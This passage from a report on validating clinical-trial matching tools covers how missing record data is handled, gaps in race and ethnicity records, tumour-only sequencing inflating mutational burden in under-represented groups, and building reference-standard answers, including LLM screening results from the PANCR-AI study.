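The last two rows matter in practice because a patient who clearly fails one criterion is ineligible, even if other criteria are unknown. A tool that labels missing information as unknown can therefore still reject many patients with incomplete records.

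*OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information* (Dameron, Besana and colleagues, 2013) compared these rules on 286 prostate cancer cases in Rennes. These are probably the cases that Campillo-Gimenez and colleagues studied, although the two papers count eligible patients differently. Staff had filled in a 65-field form for each case, but 60.9% of the values were unspecified, and even the most complete form was missing 22. No patient had all the facts needed for any of the four recruiting trials.

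Treating missing data as a failed criterion would have rejected every patient, including all 30 whom the experts proposed for the first trial and all six whom they proposed for the third. Dameron and colleagues instead had their system treat missing data as unknown. For the first trial, it ruled out 137 cases and left 149 as possible, including all 30. For the third, it ruled out 252 and left 34, including all six. Reviewers would still have to check five or six charts for each eligible patient. The team tried to shorten the first list by adding a minimum score for how aggressive the tumour looked, a rule the experts seemed to apply but had not written down. This cut the list to 67 but lost six of the 30.

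Many programs follow none of these rules consistently. They check whether the record shows that a criterion applies, and treat missing information as "no". The formal definition of matching in *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) allows this, because every criterion either matches or doesn't. Treating missing information as "no" lowers sensitivity when a missing inclusion fact removes an eligible patient, and lowers specificity and PPV when a missing exclusion fact lets an ineligible patient through.

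Both errors occurred in Texas. The query required a code for oestrogen receptors and a record of hormone-blocking drugs, and the three eligible patients it missed each lacked one or the other. It also classed tumours as HER2-negative if they had no HER2-positive code, but four of the patients it selected had HER2-positive tumours. Another ten had cancer that had spread to distant organs. The query excluded patients with codes for this, but presumably nobody had entered the codes for these ten.

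The wording of a criterion can change whether a tool accepts a patient. In an example from Dameron and colleagues, a protocol lists "absence of ischaemic heart disease" as an inclusion criterion. Doctors seldom record that a patient doesn't have a disease, so a tool that needs proof of each criterion would reject almost everyone. If the protocol instead lists "presence of ischaemic heart disease" as an exclusion criterion, the tool would accept those patients.

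Current tools handle gaps in different ways. Claessens and colleagues assumed that unclear inclusion criteria were met and unclear exclusion criteria were not, to avoid missing eligible patients. The system in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* has a status for patients who need more information. TrialGPT 2.0 lists missing facts separately from reasons against a trial, so the coordinator knows what to look up. However, it agrees with clinicians less often on its middle category. Fang and colleagues found that it matched the clinicians' consensus on 671 of the 723 patient-trial pairs that the clinicians rated a low fit, but on only 27 of the 59 that they rated a possible match.

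*SatIR* (2026) goes further and has an LLM decide, for each condition, whether missing information supports it, counts against it or leaves it open. This is close to how a doctor reads a chart. If a record never mentions a heart transplant, the patient almost certainly hasn't had one, but if it never mentions HER2, the patient's HER2 status is unknown. The LLM's judgement is still a guess about how one hospital documents its patients. The hospital can test it by taking 50 records that don't mention a criterion and asking the patients' doctors whether they meet it. Köpcke and colleagues likewise concluded that people have to decide what a blank means separately for each fact. The team should write down how it will treat blanks for each criterion before it sees any accuracy results.

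### Whose records have gaps

Sick people see doctors more, so their records contain more. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at Columbia University's hospitals in New York, and counted the days in the previous year with a laboratory result or a drug order. They measured each patient's health by the anaesthetist's rating, which depends less on the record than most such measures. After adjustment for age, diagnosis and other factors, patients with a life-threatening illness had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many with drug orders. A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results and over half had no drug orders. Many trials recruit people who are otherwise fairly well, and a matching tool is most likely to have too little data on these people.

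Other records are thin because the patient gets care elsewhere. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* names two causes: the number of competing providers nearby and whether patients get their primary care from the organisation that holds the record. The problem varies by hospital, and the time each record spans gives a rough idea of its size. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, found that 18% of patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles had records spanning six years or more, compared with 44% at Columbia. Anna's trial excluded patients who had had another cancer in the past five years, and most records at Cedars-Sinai would be too short to rule that out.

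Searching only patients with full records changes who is in the search. Acitores Cortina and colleagues applied 19 common filters, some of which select on age rather than completeness, to four datasets covering about 12 million people. Requiring at least one recorded drug left about a third of the patients at Cedars-Sinai and at Columbia. Black patients were the most affected of the known racial groups in three of the four datasets, and at Cedars-Sinai 16 of the 19 filters affected them significantly more than white patients. The Texas query similarly required a cancer clinic visit in the past 12 months, and Alkhafaji and colleagues warn that this may have excluded people with less regular care.

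Copied notes create the opposite problem by making a record look fuller than it is. Doctors often paste an old note into a new one and edit it. Dameron and colleagues cite research that found large amounts of repeated text in health records, though they give no figure. If a doctor wrote in 2023 that a patient walks two miles a day, and other doctors have pasted the sentence into their notes ever since, a tool may treat it as current. A team can check a sample of sentences by finding the first note in which each appears and using that note's date.

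A tool may also be unable to read a note because of its language. Girardeau and colleagues had to translate French and German criteria into English, partly by hand, before their platform could use them. LLMs may not need translation. The three that Claessens and colleagues tested found 83% to 92% of eligible patient-trial pairs from reports that were presumably in French. There were no English reports for comparison, so it's unclear whether the language reduced accuracy. A hospital with notes in several languages should count the notes in each language and test the tool on each. It should also check for filters on patients' preferred language. The Texas query excluded everyone who preferred a language other than English or Spanish, about 7% of the breast cancer patients, because the consent forms were available only in those two languages.

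### Errors in recorded race and ethnicity

Hospitals need race and ethnicity data to check whether a tool misses some groups more often than others, even though trials rarely select patients by either. None of the 706 characteristics in the German study concerned ethnicity. The race and ethnicity fields in health records are often empty. Race was unknown for 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia.

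Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their census answers. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3% of the health records. They were missing least often for white patients (17.7%) and much more often for Asian patients (35.2%) and for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders (39.1%). Among patients with an entry in both sources, the two entries disagreed for 8.0%.

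Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people don't always describe themselves the same way. When Ouyang and colleagues compared people's answers across censuses, 7.2% differed. But many of the errors seem to come from the forms that particular practices use. Ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the patients listed as Hispanic in the census but non-Hispanic in their health records. Many large practices had no patients recorded as multiracial, which suggests that their forms didn't allow that answer. A hospital can look for the same pattern by counting the patients in each category at each clinic.

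In smaller studies, researchers asked people directly. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared records with the answers of 4,333 parents in three US health systems. The recorded race was wrong for as many as one child in five in one system and one in nine in the other two. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which records correctly identified 70.9% of people who called themselves Black and 83.8% of those who called themselves Hispanic. The surest way to correct the records is to ask patients their race and ethnicity, at least those in the sample that the hospital will use to test the tool.

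### A completeness table for one trial

Suppose Anna's hospital has 500 patients who had breast cancer surgery in the past six years, and wants to find which of them match a trial with six criteria. The trial and the counts below are invented. Each count includes only patients from the count to its left.

| Criterion | Where staff record it | Present | Recent enough | Readable | If there is no usable evidence |
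|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: aged 18 or over | Date of birth | 500 | 500 | 500 | Does not arise |
| Inclusion: tumour is HER2-negative | Pathology report | 480 | 480 | 310 | Unknown; coordinator opens the scan |
| Inclusion: 24 to 60 months of hormone-blocking drugs | Drug list, clinic notes | 430 | 350 | 350 | Unknown; coordinator asks the oncologist |
| Inclusion: normal kidney test in the past three months | Laboratory values | 410 | 190 | 190 | Unknown; blood test after consent |
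| Inclusion: able to do at least light work | Clinic notes | 260 | 150 | 145 | Unknown; coordinator asks the oncologist |
| Exclusion: earlier clot in a deep vein | Diagnosis codes, clinic notes | 70 | 70 | 65 | Assume no clot; investigator asks the patient |

For the clot, "present" means that the record states whether the patient had one. If the tool rejected patients for missing information, it could put forward at most 65 of the 500, however many were eligible. The actual number would be lower because some of those 65 patients' records lack other facts.

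The HER2 row is the easiest to improve. The hospital has HER2 results for 170 more patients in scanned reports, and text-recognition software might make most of them readable. The kidney row doesn't need to be fixed before the search, since the trial will repeat the test.

But the hospital should split the kidney row by where patients get their care. Suppose 300 of the 500 get all their care at this hospital, and 150 of them (50%) have a recent result. Of the 200 who are partly treated elsewhere, only 40 (20%) have one. A tool that ranks patients by the share of inclusion criteria they meet would push the second group down the list for lack of a routine blood test, so the hospital should leave this criterion out of the ranking.

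## Checking the genomic data

Many cancer trials accept only patients whose tumours have a particular genetic change. To apply such a criterion, a tool needs a laboratory result from sequencing the tumour's DNA. A completeness table shows how many patients have a result, but even a recent, readable result can be wrong. Some of these errors are more common in patients of African or Asian ancestry.

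### What a biomarker criterion asks for

A biomarker is a measurable feature, in these trials usually a feature of the tumour. Most genomic criteria ask for one of four kinds:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named mutation | A small change at a known place in one gene | KRAS G12D, a change at position 12 of the KRAS protein |
| Fusion | Parts of two genes joined together | BCR-ABL |
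| Copy-number change | Extra or missing copies of a gene | Extra copies of EGFR |
| Tumour mutational burden | The number of protein-changing mutations per million letters of DNA (a megabase) | At least 10 per megabase |

The first three each depend on a single finding, but mutational burden is a count, so a few variants counted by mistake can push a patient over the cut-off. OncLive's *Tumor Agnostic Role of TMB Biomarker Faces Challenges* reports that in June 2020 FDA approved pembrolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, for solid tumours with at least 10 mutations per megabase. Immunotherapy trials also select patients by mutational burden.

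### From tissue sample to match

Ben, another invented patient, has colorectal cancer. A laboratory extracts DNA from a piece of his tumour and sequences a panel, which is a fixed set of genes. Software compares the sequence with a reference human genome and lists the differences, called variants. Some of these arose in the tumour, and Ben inherited the others, which are in every cell of his body and mostly harmless. The laboratory removes the inherited variants from the list, ideally by also sequencing a matched normal sample (his blood or other healthy tissue), and reports the rest. Ben's report lists KRAS G12D.

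MatchMiner, an open-source tool from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, receives such results as structured data. Klein, Mazor and colleagues (2022) explain in *MatchMiner* that curators rewrite each trial's genomic criteria as conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". In their example, one arm of a trial requires colorectal cancer and any KRAS mutation at position 12 except G12C. Ben matches that arm. The other arm accepts solid tumours other than breast cancer that have extra copies of EGFR or an insertion in one part of the gene, so Ben doesn't match it. MatchMiner checks patients against each arm separately because one arm can be full while another is still recruiting. It recalculates every match each night.

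The tool considers genomic findings, cancer type, age and sex, but not earlier treatment or laboratory values, so its matches need review. For several early-phase trials, Dana-Farber staff kept only matches that met extra conditions, such as an upcoming appointment, read scan reports for signs that the cancer was growing, and then contacted the patient's doctor.

From 2016 to 2021, MatchMiner contributed to 166 consents, 20% of the 847 it could have influenced. Half of these patients consented within 195 days of their report entering the system, compared with 250 days for other patients who joined the same trials. The patients weren't randomised, so the difference may be partly because some doctors were already keener on trials. Klein and colleagues also counted only people who consented, so we can't tell from their results how many suitable patients the tool missed.

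Swaminathan, Amallraja and colleagues (2025), in *CancerTrialMatch*, describe a simpler tool for a community cancer centre in South Dakota that found MatchMiner too complex to set up. It fetches each trial's title, phase and sponsor from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Staff type in the biomarkers, disease stage and eligibility criteria, and clinicians then filter the trials. Swaminathan and colleagues report no figures on matching accuracy. Herrero Colomina, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world experience of Molecular Tumour Boards for clinical decision-making for cancer patients*, surveyed 44 people at British meetings that discuss genomic results. Respondents were often unsure how far to trust trial finders, which suggested unsuitable trials and missed relevant ones.

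Both tools depend on people entering each trial's criteria correctly, and an error affects every patient compared with that trial. At Dana-Farber, a second curator checks each entry, and the team reviews all open trials every three months. A hospital can also test the tool with invented patients. For the colorectal arm, a patient with KRAS G12D should match and one with KRAS G12C should not.

### Patients with no usable result

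The simplest failure is that nobody sequenced the tumour. *Trends and Disparities in the Use of Next-Generation Sequencing* (Hage Chehade, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) covers 63,294 US patients diagnosed with advanced cancer between 2018 and 2022, 41% of whom had no sequencing result by January 2023.

| Advanced cancer | Never sequenced | Sequenced within a year, if diagnosed in 2018 | Sequenced within a year, if diagnosed in 2022 |
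|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 59.7% | 13.0% | 39.3% |
| Prostate | 50.2% | 10.3% | 37.1% |
| Pancreatic | 48.8% | 29.8% | 62.2% |
| Lung (non-small-cell) | 34.1% | 41.9% | 74.5% |
| Colorectal | 33.0% | 41.2% | 78.1% |

Testing is spreading quickly, but access is unequal. After adjustment for income, insurance and other factors, Black patients waited 1.4 times as long as white patients for sequencing in lung and colorectal cancer, and 1.5 times as long in pancreatic cancer. Hispanic patients waited 1.4 times as long in breast and colorectal cancer, and 1.6 times as long in prostate cancer. Lung cancer patients from the poorest areas waited 1.6 times as long as those from the richest. Patients at academic centres also waited longer than those at community clinics, 2.3 times as long for lung cancer, so being a research hospital doesn't guarantee prompt testing. A systematic review, *Are There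 Socio‐Demographic Inequalities*, found less tumour testing among non-white, older and poorer patients and those without private insurance.

Late testing can also exclude patients from trials. Of the breast cancer patients sequenced after their cancer became advanced, only 17.6% had the test before their first treatment for it, compared with 64.8% of lung cancer patients. The other breast cancer patients would be matched to a trial of first treatments too late to join it.

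A hospital can check for this failure by listing everyone with the right cancer and stage, then counting how many have a genomic test result, split by race, insurance and neighbourhood income. Because missing evidence should be treated as unknown, the tool should keep untested patients on a separate list so that doctors can consider ordering a test.

A patient may also have had a test that did not cover the right gene. Dana-Farber uses one panel of about 450 genes and another of 88 genes for blood cancers. If a gene is not on the panel, "not detected" means only that it was not tested. Panels also differ in the types of change they detect. Klein and colleagues list fusions and other rearrangements among the findings of the larger panel, but only mutations and copy-number changes for the smaller one. *Genomic Profiling of Breast Cancer in an Ecuadorian Cohort* reports that its 94-gene panel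 could not detect rearrangements either.

Treating an untested gene as normal causes the same errors as reading any other gap in the record as "no". Klein and colleagues advise curators to leave out criteria for which the hospital has no data. This avoids wrong rejections, but someone then has to check those criteria manually.

To determine whether a patient was tested for a genomic change, the tool can use a table of the genes and types of change that each version of each panel covers. It should look up every genomic criterion in this table before it reads the patient's result. The hospital can then take 20 patients tested on its smallest panel, pick a gene that isn't on that panel, and confirm that the tool labels all 20 "not tested" for that gene.

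Some patients have had the right test at another hospital, but the report exists only as a scan. In MatchMiner, a clinician can type the findings from an outside report into a search form. This helps find trials for that one patient, but a study team searching the hospital's patients for its own trial would still miss them. Hospitals can estimate how many patients are affected by searching notes for the names of outside laboratories and counting the patients who have no structured result. If staff or text-recognition software then transcribe the reports, a second person should re-enter a sample to check for errors, because a single wrong character, such as KRAS G12C instead of G12D, would exclude Ben from his trial.

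### Names and dates

Genes, variants and cancer types go by several names. For example, HER2 and ERBB2 are the same gene, and a protocol may use one name while the laboratory uses the other. Klein and colleagues also warn that laboratories' software identifies variants in different ways, which makes results harder to combine.

Protocols also describe the same change at different levels of detail. For example, the tool in *OncoCTMiner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) maps EGFR L858R, a mutation common in lung cancer, to four standard terms: the exact mutation, activating mutations in EGFR, mutations in exon 21 (one segment of the gene), and any EGFR mutation. Searching only for "L858R" would miss trials that use the other three descriptions. Xu and colleagues interpret inclusion criteria loosely and exclusion criteria tightly, accepting more false positives so that human reviewers see more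 of the relevant trials.

A team can test whether the software recognizes different names for the same genomic finding by writing one finding in every form its laboratories and protocols use. All versions should lead to the same trials. The test also needs similar findings that should not match, because software that matches names too loosely might treat every EGFR change as activating.

A correctly named result can still be out of date, because tumours can gain mutations during treatment. In breast cancer, for example, ESR1 mutations often appear after hormone-blocking drugs, so an older sample may not contain them. MatchMiner updates its matches nightly, but the patient's sample stays the same, and half of the patients who consented to a trial through it did so more than six months after their report arrived. The sample may also be much older than the report, because laboratories sometimes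 sequence stored tissue removed years earlier.

The hospital should store the date of the tissue or blood sample for each result and compare it with the dates of later treatments. If the patient has since started a drug that could have changed the relevant gene, the tool should flag the result for review. A new test takes time. The British respondents said that analysing tumour DNA from blood usually took less than three weeks, but that it could be up to two months after the blood sample before the result was discussed. Trial criteria also change, and if they are reviewed only every three months, the tool could use an outdated criterion for weeks.

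### Inherited variants taken for tumour mutations

The last failure begins in the laboratory. About 90% of clinical laboratories sequence tumours without a matched normal sample, according to *AncestryGeni*. Instead, they remove any variants listed in reference databases of variants found in the general population. If Ben had inherited a rare variant that no database listed, it would stay in his report and look like a tumour mutation.

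Collections of tumour mutations also contain such variants. *Identification of germline population variants misclassified as cancer-associated somatic variants* (Pollard, Wilkerson and Rajagopal, 2024) compared COSMIC, a catalogue of tumour mutations, with gnomAD, a database of variants in the general population. Of 1,906,732 variants in COSMIC, 6,957 (0.36%) also appeared in gnomAD. These variants affected 192 of 208 cancer genes, including EGFR and ALK, which many trials target. Of the overlapping variants, 76% occurred in gnomAD's African and African American group, compared with 59% to 67% in each of the other groups, and 1,019 occurred only in the African and African American group.

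Pollard and colleagues call all 6,957 overlapping variants misclassified, which is probably too strong. The same DNA change can be inherited by one person and arise in another person's tumour. The overlap works better as a list of variants to check.

A matched normal sample shows whether a particular patient's variant is inherited or arose in the tumour. Without one, a molecular pathologist can look the variant up in gnomAD and check what share of the tumour sample's DNA readings contain it. A variant inherited from one parent usually appears in about half of the readings, while a tumour mutation often appears in fewer because the sample also contains healthy cells. Extra or missing gene copies can make the two harder to distinguish. The hospital should also record whether each trial criterion requires a tumour mutation, an inherited one or either, since some trials recruit people with inherited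 BRCA mutations.

Incomplete databases also make inherited cancer risk harder to assess. When a laboratory has too little evidence to call a variant harmful or harmless, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance". Farooqi, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels*, note that earlier studies found these variants more often in other racial and ethnic groups than in non-Hispanic white patients, because the databases contain fewer people from those groups. The Ecuadorian study also found a high proportion of uncertain variants, and without matched normal samples it could not reliably distinguish inherited variants from tumour mutations.

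A trial that requires a harmful BRCA1 mutation will usually exclude a patient whose variant is classified as uncertain, even if the variant is in fact harmful. The tool should show uncertain variants to a reviewer instead of counting them as negative. Periodically asking the laboratory whether it has reclassified any of them also helps.

### Ancestry and mutational burden

The effect on mutational burden can be large, because every inherited variant that passes the filter adds to the count. In *Inflation of tumor mutation burden by tumor-only sequencing in under-represented groups*, Asmann, Parikh and colleagues (2021) analysed tumour and matched normal samples from 126 Black and 575 white patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They calculated each patient's burden with the normal sample, then recalculated it using only the tumour sample and two public databases.

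| How the team removed inherited variants | Mean burden, Black patients | Mean burden, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Matched normal sample | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Removed every variant in the databases | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Removed variants with a frequency of at least 0.1% | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Removed variants with a frequency of at least 1% | 22.4 | 13.5 |

The loosest filter added 16 mutations per megabase for Black patients and 8 for white patients. Only 8.6% of the more than 60,000 people in one of the databases had African ancestry, while 54.9% had European ancestry. People of African ancestry also tend to have more variants, so more remain when a filter removes only the common ones.

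Removing every listed variant nearly eliminated the difference in inflation between the groups. Results for individual patients remained unreliable, since their mutation burdens still correlated poorly with those calculated using matched normal samples. A strict filter can also remove real tumour mutations that match a listed variant. Hospitals should therefore ask laboratories which filter they use and whether they sequence a normal sample.

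Myeloma is not a typical target for these immunotherapy drugs, but the same pattern appears in other cancers. Tempus (2022), which sells tumour sequencing, reported that tumour-only tests gave median burdens of 6.3 in Black, 5.8 in Asian and 4.7 in white patients. Tests with matched normal samples gave medians of 2.6, 2.1 and 2.6, respectively.

*Ancestry-Driven Recalibration of Tumor Mutational Burden and Disparate Clinical Outcomes* (Nassar, Adib and colleagues, 2022) used genetic ancestry, which is more precise than recorded race, in a study of more than 2,000 patients who had received immunotherapy. Medical Xpress' *Cancer biomarker data is not diverse* (2022) reports that, based on the study's results, tumour-only tests would be expected to misclassify 21% of patients of European ancestry, 37% of those of Asian ancestry and 44% of those of African ancestry as having a high tumour mutational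 burden.

The team proposed recalibrating tumour-only results by ancestry and tried this on patients with lung cancer. After the correction, a high burden was associated with better outcomes only in patients of European ancestry. The study included few patients from other groups, so it may have been too small to detect a benefit in them. Still, an accurate count does not guarantee that a cut-off of 10 selects the right patients in every group.

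Another correction uses machine learning. McLaughlin, Asthana and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, accurate, and racially unbiased pan-cancer tumor-only variant calling*, trained models to separate inherited variants from tumour mutations, using information such as how often each variant appears in the DNA readings. Agreement with mutation burdens calculated using matched normal samples (*R*², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.006 to between 0.71 and 0.76. Two of the three models removed the significant difference between Black and white patients, although the comparison included few Black patients.

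Krishnamachari, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved tumor-only variant calling and mutation burden estimation with VarNet-T* that a newer model misclassified 5% of 1,000 tumours at the cut-off of 10. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 88%, compared with 55% for the next best method. It was still most accurate for patients of European ancestry.

Not every tumour-only test has this bias. *Validation of Immunotherapy Response Score as Predictive of Pan-solid Tumor Anti-PD-1/PD-L1 Benefit* found little or no inflation in non-European patients with StrataNGS, a commercial test. The evidence comes from the test's maker, but it is plausible because the choice of filter mattered so much in the myeloma study. Some differences between groups are also real. *The clinical and molecular landscape of breast cancer* found a lower burden in patients of South Asian ancestry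 than in those of European ancestry. Comparing average burdens between groups is therefore not enough to show bias, and a hospital should ask its laboratory for paired and tumour-only results from the same patients, split by genetic ancestry.

### How a cut-off admits the wrong patient

Carol, an invented patient of West African ancestry, has lung cancer. An immunotherapy trial requires patients to have a tumour mutational burden of at least 10 mutations per megabase. Her laboratory uses a tumour-only panel that examines 0.8 megabases, as does FoundationOne CDx, the test the FDA approved for selecting patients for pembrolizumab. The count below is simplified, since laboratories differ in which mutations they include.

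| | Variants | Variants per megabase |
|---|---|---|
| True tumour mutations | 5 | 5 / 0.8 = 6.25 |
| Rare inherited variants that passed the filter | 4 | 4 / 0.8 = 5 |
| Reported burden | 9 | 9 / 0.8 = 11.25 |

The matching tool receives the figure 11.25 and correctly finds that it is above 10. Formal screening may not catch the mistake if the trial accepts the existing report. Carol could then receive a drug that is unlikely to help her and can cause severe immune reactions. OncLive reports that in the results that led to pembrolizumab's approval, tumours shrank in only 6.3% of patients with a burden below 10. Enrolling patients like Carol could also make the drug look less effective than it is in the intended group.

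A reviewer could catch the error if the tool also stored the panel, its size and whether the laboratory had a normal sample. On this panel each variant adds 1.25 to the burden, so three wrongly counted variants would raise Carol's burden from 6.25 to the cut-off of 10. The laboratory could sequence her blood, find the four inherited variants there, and correct the burden to 6.25.

Panel size alone can make results hard to compare. MSK-IMPACT, a test from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, covers 1.1 megabases, so a tumor needs 11 mutations to reach 10 per megabase, compared with eight on the smaller panel. Panels also examine different parts of the genome, and *Probabilistic Mixture Models Improve Calibration of Panel-derived Tumor Mutational Burden* (Anaya, Sidhom and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier advice to calibrate each panel against sequencing of all protein-coding genes. *FOCR/NCI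 TMB Calibration Tool* (McShane, Yee and Xie) provides software for this that gives each converted value a 95% range. If the range includes 10, the matching tool should label the criterion "unknown" and flag it for review.

It is fairer to ask for a matched normal sample from any patient, whatever their recorded race, whose tumour-only result falls in the range where the laboratory's own paired data show frequent errors. Rejecting all tumour-only results would exclude too many people, and a higher cut-off for patients recorded as Black would rely on a poor substitute for genetic ancestry. However, the range will not correct for ancestry if the calibration samples came mostly from white patients. With a filter as loose as the worst one in the myeloma study, even a reported burden of 20 could be wrong.

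## Building the set of correct answers

To score a matching tool, a hospital needs a set of patient-trial pairs whose correct answers it already knows. These answers are the reference standard. Mistakes in the standard distort every accuracy figure, and a tool that repeats those mistakes will score better than one that avoids them.

The team first has to define "eligible". For prescreening, a sensible definition is that a careful expert who read the same records on the same day would send the patient on to formal screening. Carol, whose laboratory overstated her mutational burden, was eligible by this definition, because the expert would have read the same value, 11.25, in her report as the tool did. Only a new test could reveal the laboratory's error, so a hospital that wants to find such errors must also compare some answers with new test results.

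### Four sources of answers

| Source | What it records | Main weakness | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past enrolment | Who joined the trial | Eligible patients who declined, or whom nobody approached, count as ineligible | Checking that the tool finds known participants |
| One coordinator's review | One person's reading of the chart | Nobody notices the reviewer's slips | Pilot tests |
| Two independent reviews, with a third expert settling disagreements | What the record supports | Takes a lot of expert time; can't reveal errors in the record | Main test of accuracy |
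| Formal screening results | Who passed the trial's own checks | Exist only for patients who consented | Checking flagged patients |

Single reviewers make mistakes even on easy material. In Kern's study of TrialTriage, five clinicians each sorted 30 of the invented cases against seven criteria. They got 96.7% right on average, but two of them accepted an 83-year-old for a trial with an upper age limit of 80. Real charts are harder, and the human screener in San Antonio missed seven of 11 eligible patients. If that screener's answers had been the standard, a tool that found all 11 would have been marked wrong on seven of them.

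Formal screening is the most thorough check, but it covers only patients willing to undergo it. Its results can help show how many flagged patients were eligible, but not how many eligible patients the tool missed. Screening logs also need careful reading because centres count failures differently. Kern cites a failure rate of about 25% for phase I trials, but the rate was 78.2% at a centre that also counted prescreening mistakes.

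Developers often settle for weaker answers. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) examined 31 studies and found that developers who trained a model for the task generally took the answers from past enrolments, researchers' own matches or other LLMs.

### Why past enrolment is a poor label

An eligible patient enrols only if someone notices that she fits, the trial has a free place, her doctor mentions it, and she agrees. If any of these steps fails, using enrolment data as the standard would mislabel her as ineligible. Some of the French oncologists whom La Rosa and colleagues interviewed forgot that a trial was still recruiting, and each eligible patient they overlooked for that reason would be mislabelled. In Texas, 13 of the 21 patients known to be eligible never enrolled.

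PANCR-AI, a pancreatic cancer study by Claessens and colleagues, provides data to estimate how much scoring a tool against enrolment can lower its measured PPV. The study covers 85 patients and 12 trials, which gave 341 patient-trial pairs. Oncologists judged 180 of these pairs potentially eligible, but the trials' records show only 32 enrolments. A tool that agreed with the oncologists on every pair would therefore have a PPV of at most 32/180, or 18%, when scored against enrolment.

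Part of this gap would exist even if nobody had overlooked a patient. The patients had a median of four open trials each, and few could have joined more than one. Some of the 180 pairs would also have failed on blood results that the oncologists didn't see. But enrolment data can't distinguish these cases from those in which everyone overlooked the patient.

The problem is worse when developers also train a model on enrolment. If doctors at a hospital rarely offered trials to people over 75, the model will learn that older patients are poor candidates. A test against enrolment at the same hospital will then score the model higher for leaving them out. In PANCR-AI, patients who had joined a trial had a median age of 62, compared with 70 for those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant and may have had medical causes, but a model trained on enrolment would still learn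 it.

Doctors' decisions about which trial to offer have a similar weakness. ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI may be key to streamline patient allocation to clinical trials* describes a test of a commercial LLM platform on 108 patients referred to a phase I unit. Clinical review confirmed 41 of the platform's 47 matches. Where the platform differed from the experts' allocation decisions, the main reasons were full trials and incomplete referral data. A full trial is a good reason not to offer a place, but it doesn't make the patient ineligible, so hospitals should record whether a trial has free places separately from whether the patient is eligible.

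Enrolment records are useful as an early check on a tool. People who joined a trial almost certainly met its criteria when they enrolled, so if the tool rejects many of them, the team should find out why before paying for expert review.

### Double review in PANCR-AI

Claessens and colleagues used the third source in the table. They paired each patient's pre-treatment tumour board report with every suitable trial open on the day the board met. Two oncologists who had not treated the patient checked each criterion without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled disagreements. Three LLMs, all since superseded, received the same reports, criteria and instructions.

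| Model | Eligible pairs accepted, of 180 | Ineligible pairs rejected, of 161 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 151 | 148 | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 150 | 149 | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 166 | 149 | 92.2% | 92.6% |

Mistral's higher sensitivity was statistically significant, and the team suggests that its French training data helped. The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria. The models took 2.5 to 3.2 hours for all 341 pairs, while the oncologists took 44.7 hours, or about eight minutes per pair.

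The paper's table appears to have its false-negative and false-positive columns swapped. It lists 13 false negatives and 29 false positives for GPT-4.5, but the stated sensitivity of 83.9% is 151/(151 + 29), which implies 29 false negatives. Recalculating from the columns as printed would give GPT-4.5 a PPV of 83.9% instead of 92.1%.

The two oncologists' agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

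kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The third oncologist had to settle only seven cases, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.83. If about half the pairs are eligible, two reviewers would agree on about 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean that they agreed on roughly 91.5% of pairs and disagreed on 29. Perhaps the two figures are based on different things. A validation report should give the number of disagreements as well as kappa, and state whether the figures are based on pairs or single criteria.

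Because PANCR-AI counted unclear criteria in the patient's favour, "eligible" means only that nothing in the report ruled the patient out. The oncologists and the models both applied this rule to the same summaries, so the study can't show how many of the 180 pairs would have remained eligible after a review of the full chart.

A hospital can adapt the method as follows:

1. Write a rule for each criterion before the review starts, including what a blank in the record means.
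2. Give reviewers everything the tool will read, but not the tool's answers.
3. Ask them to label each criterion met, not met or unknown, and to copy the passage that supports the label.
4. Have a third expert settle disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.
5. Keep the original labels, and mark pairs on which the experts still can't agree as ambiguous.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In one of their TrialGPT 2.0 tests, Fang and colleagues collected three annotations for each pair and brought in a fourth clinician when these differed, but one of the three annotators could see the tool's output. People who see a machine's answer tend to accept it, even when they should correct it. This automation bias would shift the set of correct answers towards the tool's output.

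At 20 minutes per chart, reviewing the full charts for 300 patient-trial pairs twice takes 200 hours, plus the time needed to settle disagreements. Even so, 300 carefully reviewed pairs are better than 3,000 labelled by whether the patient enrolled, because a larger sample doesn't correct a systematic error.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

TRIAGE screens cancer patients using full health records and trial protocols. Patel and colleagues developed it on 4,094 patient-trial pairs, from 628 patients and 148 trials. The test set had 820 pairs, from 26 trials and 198 patients with breast, lung or pancreatic cancer. They had more data than Claessens and colleagues, but only part of it had expert answers. Research coordinators reviewed a stratified random sample of 100 test pairs, which covered 83 patients and 21 trials and required 1,770 decisions on single criteria.

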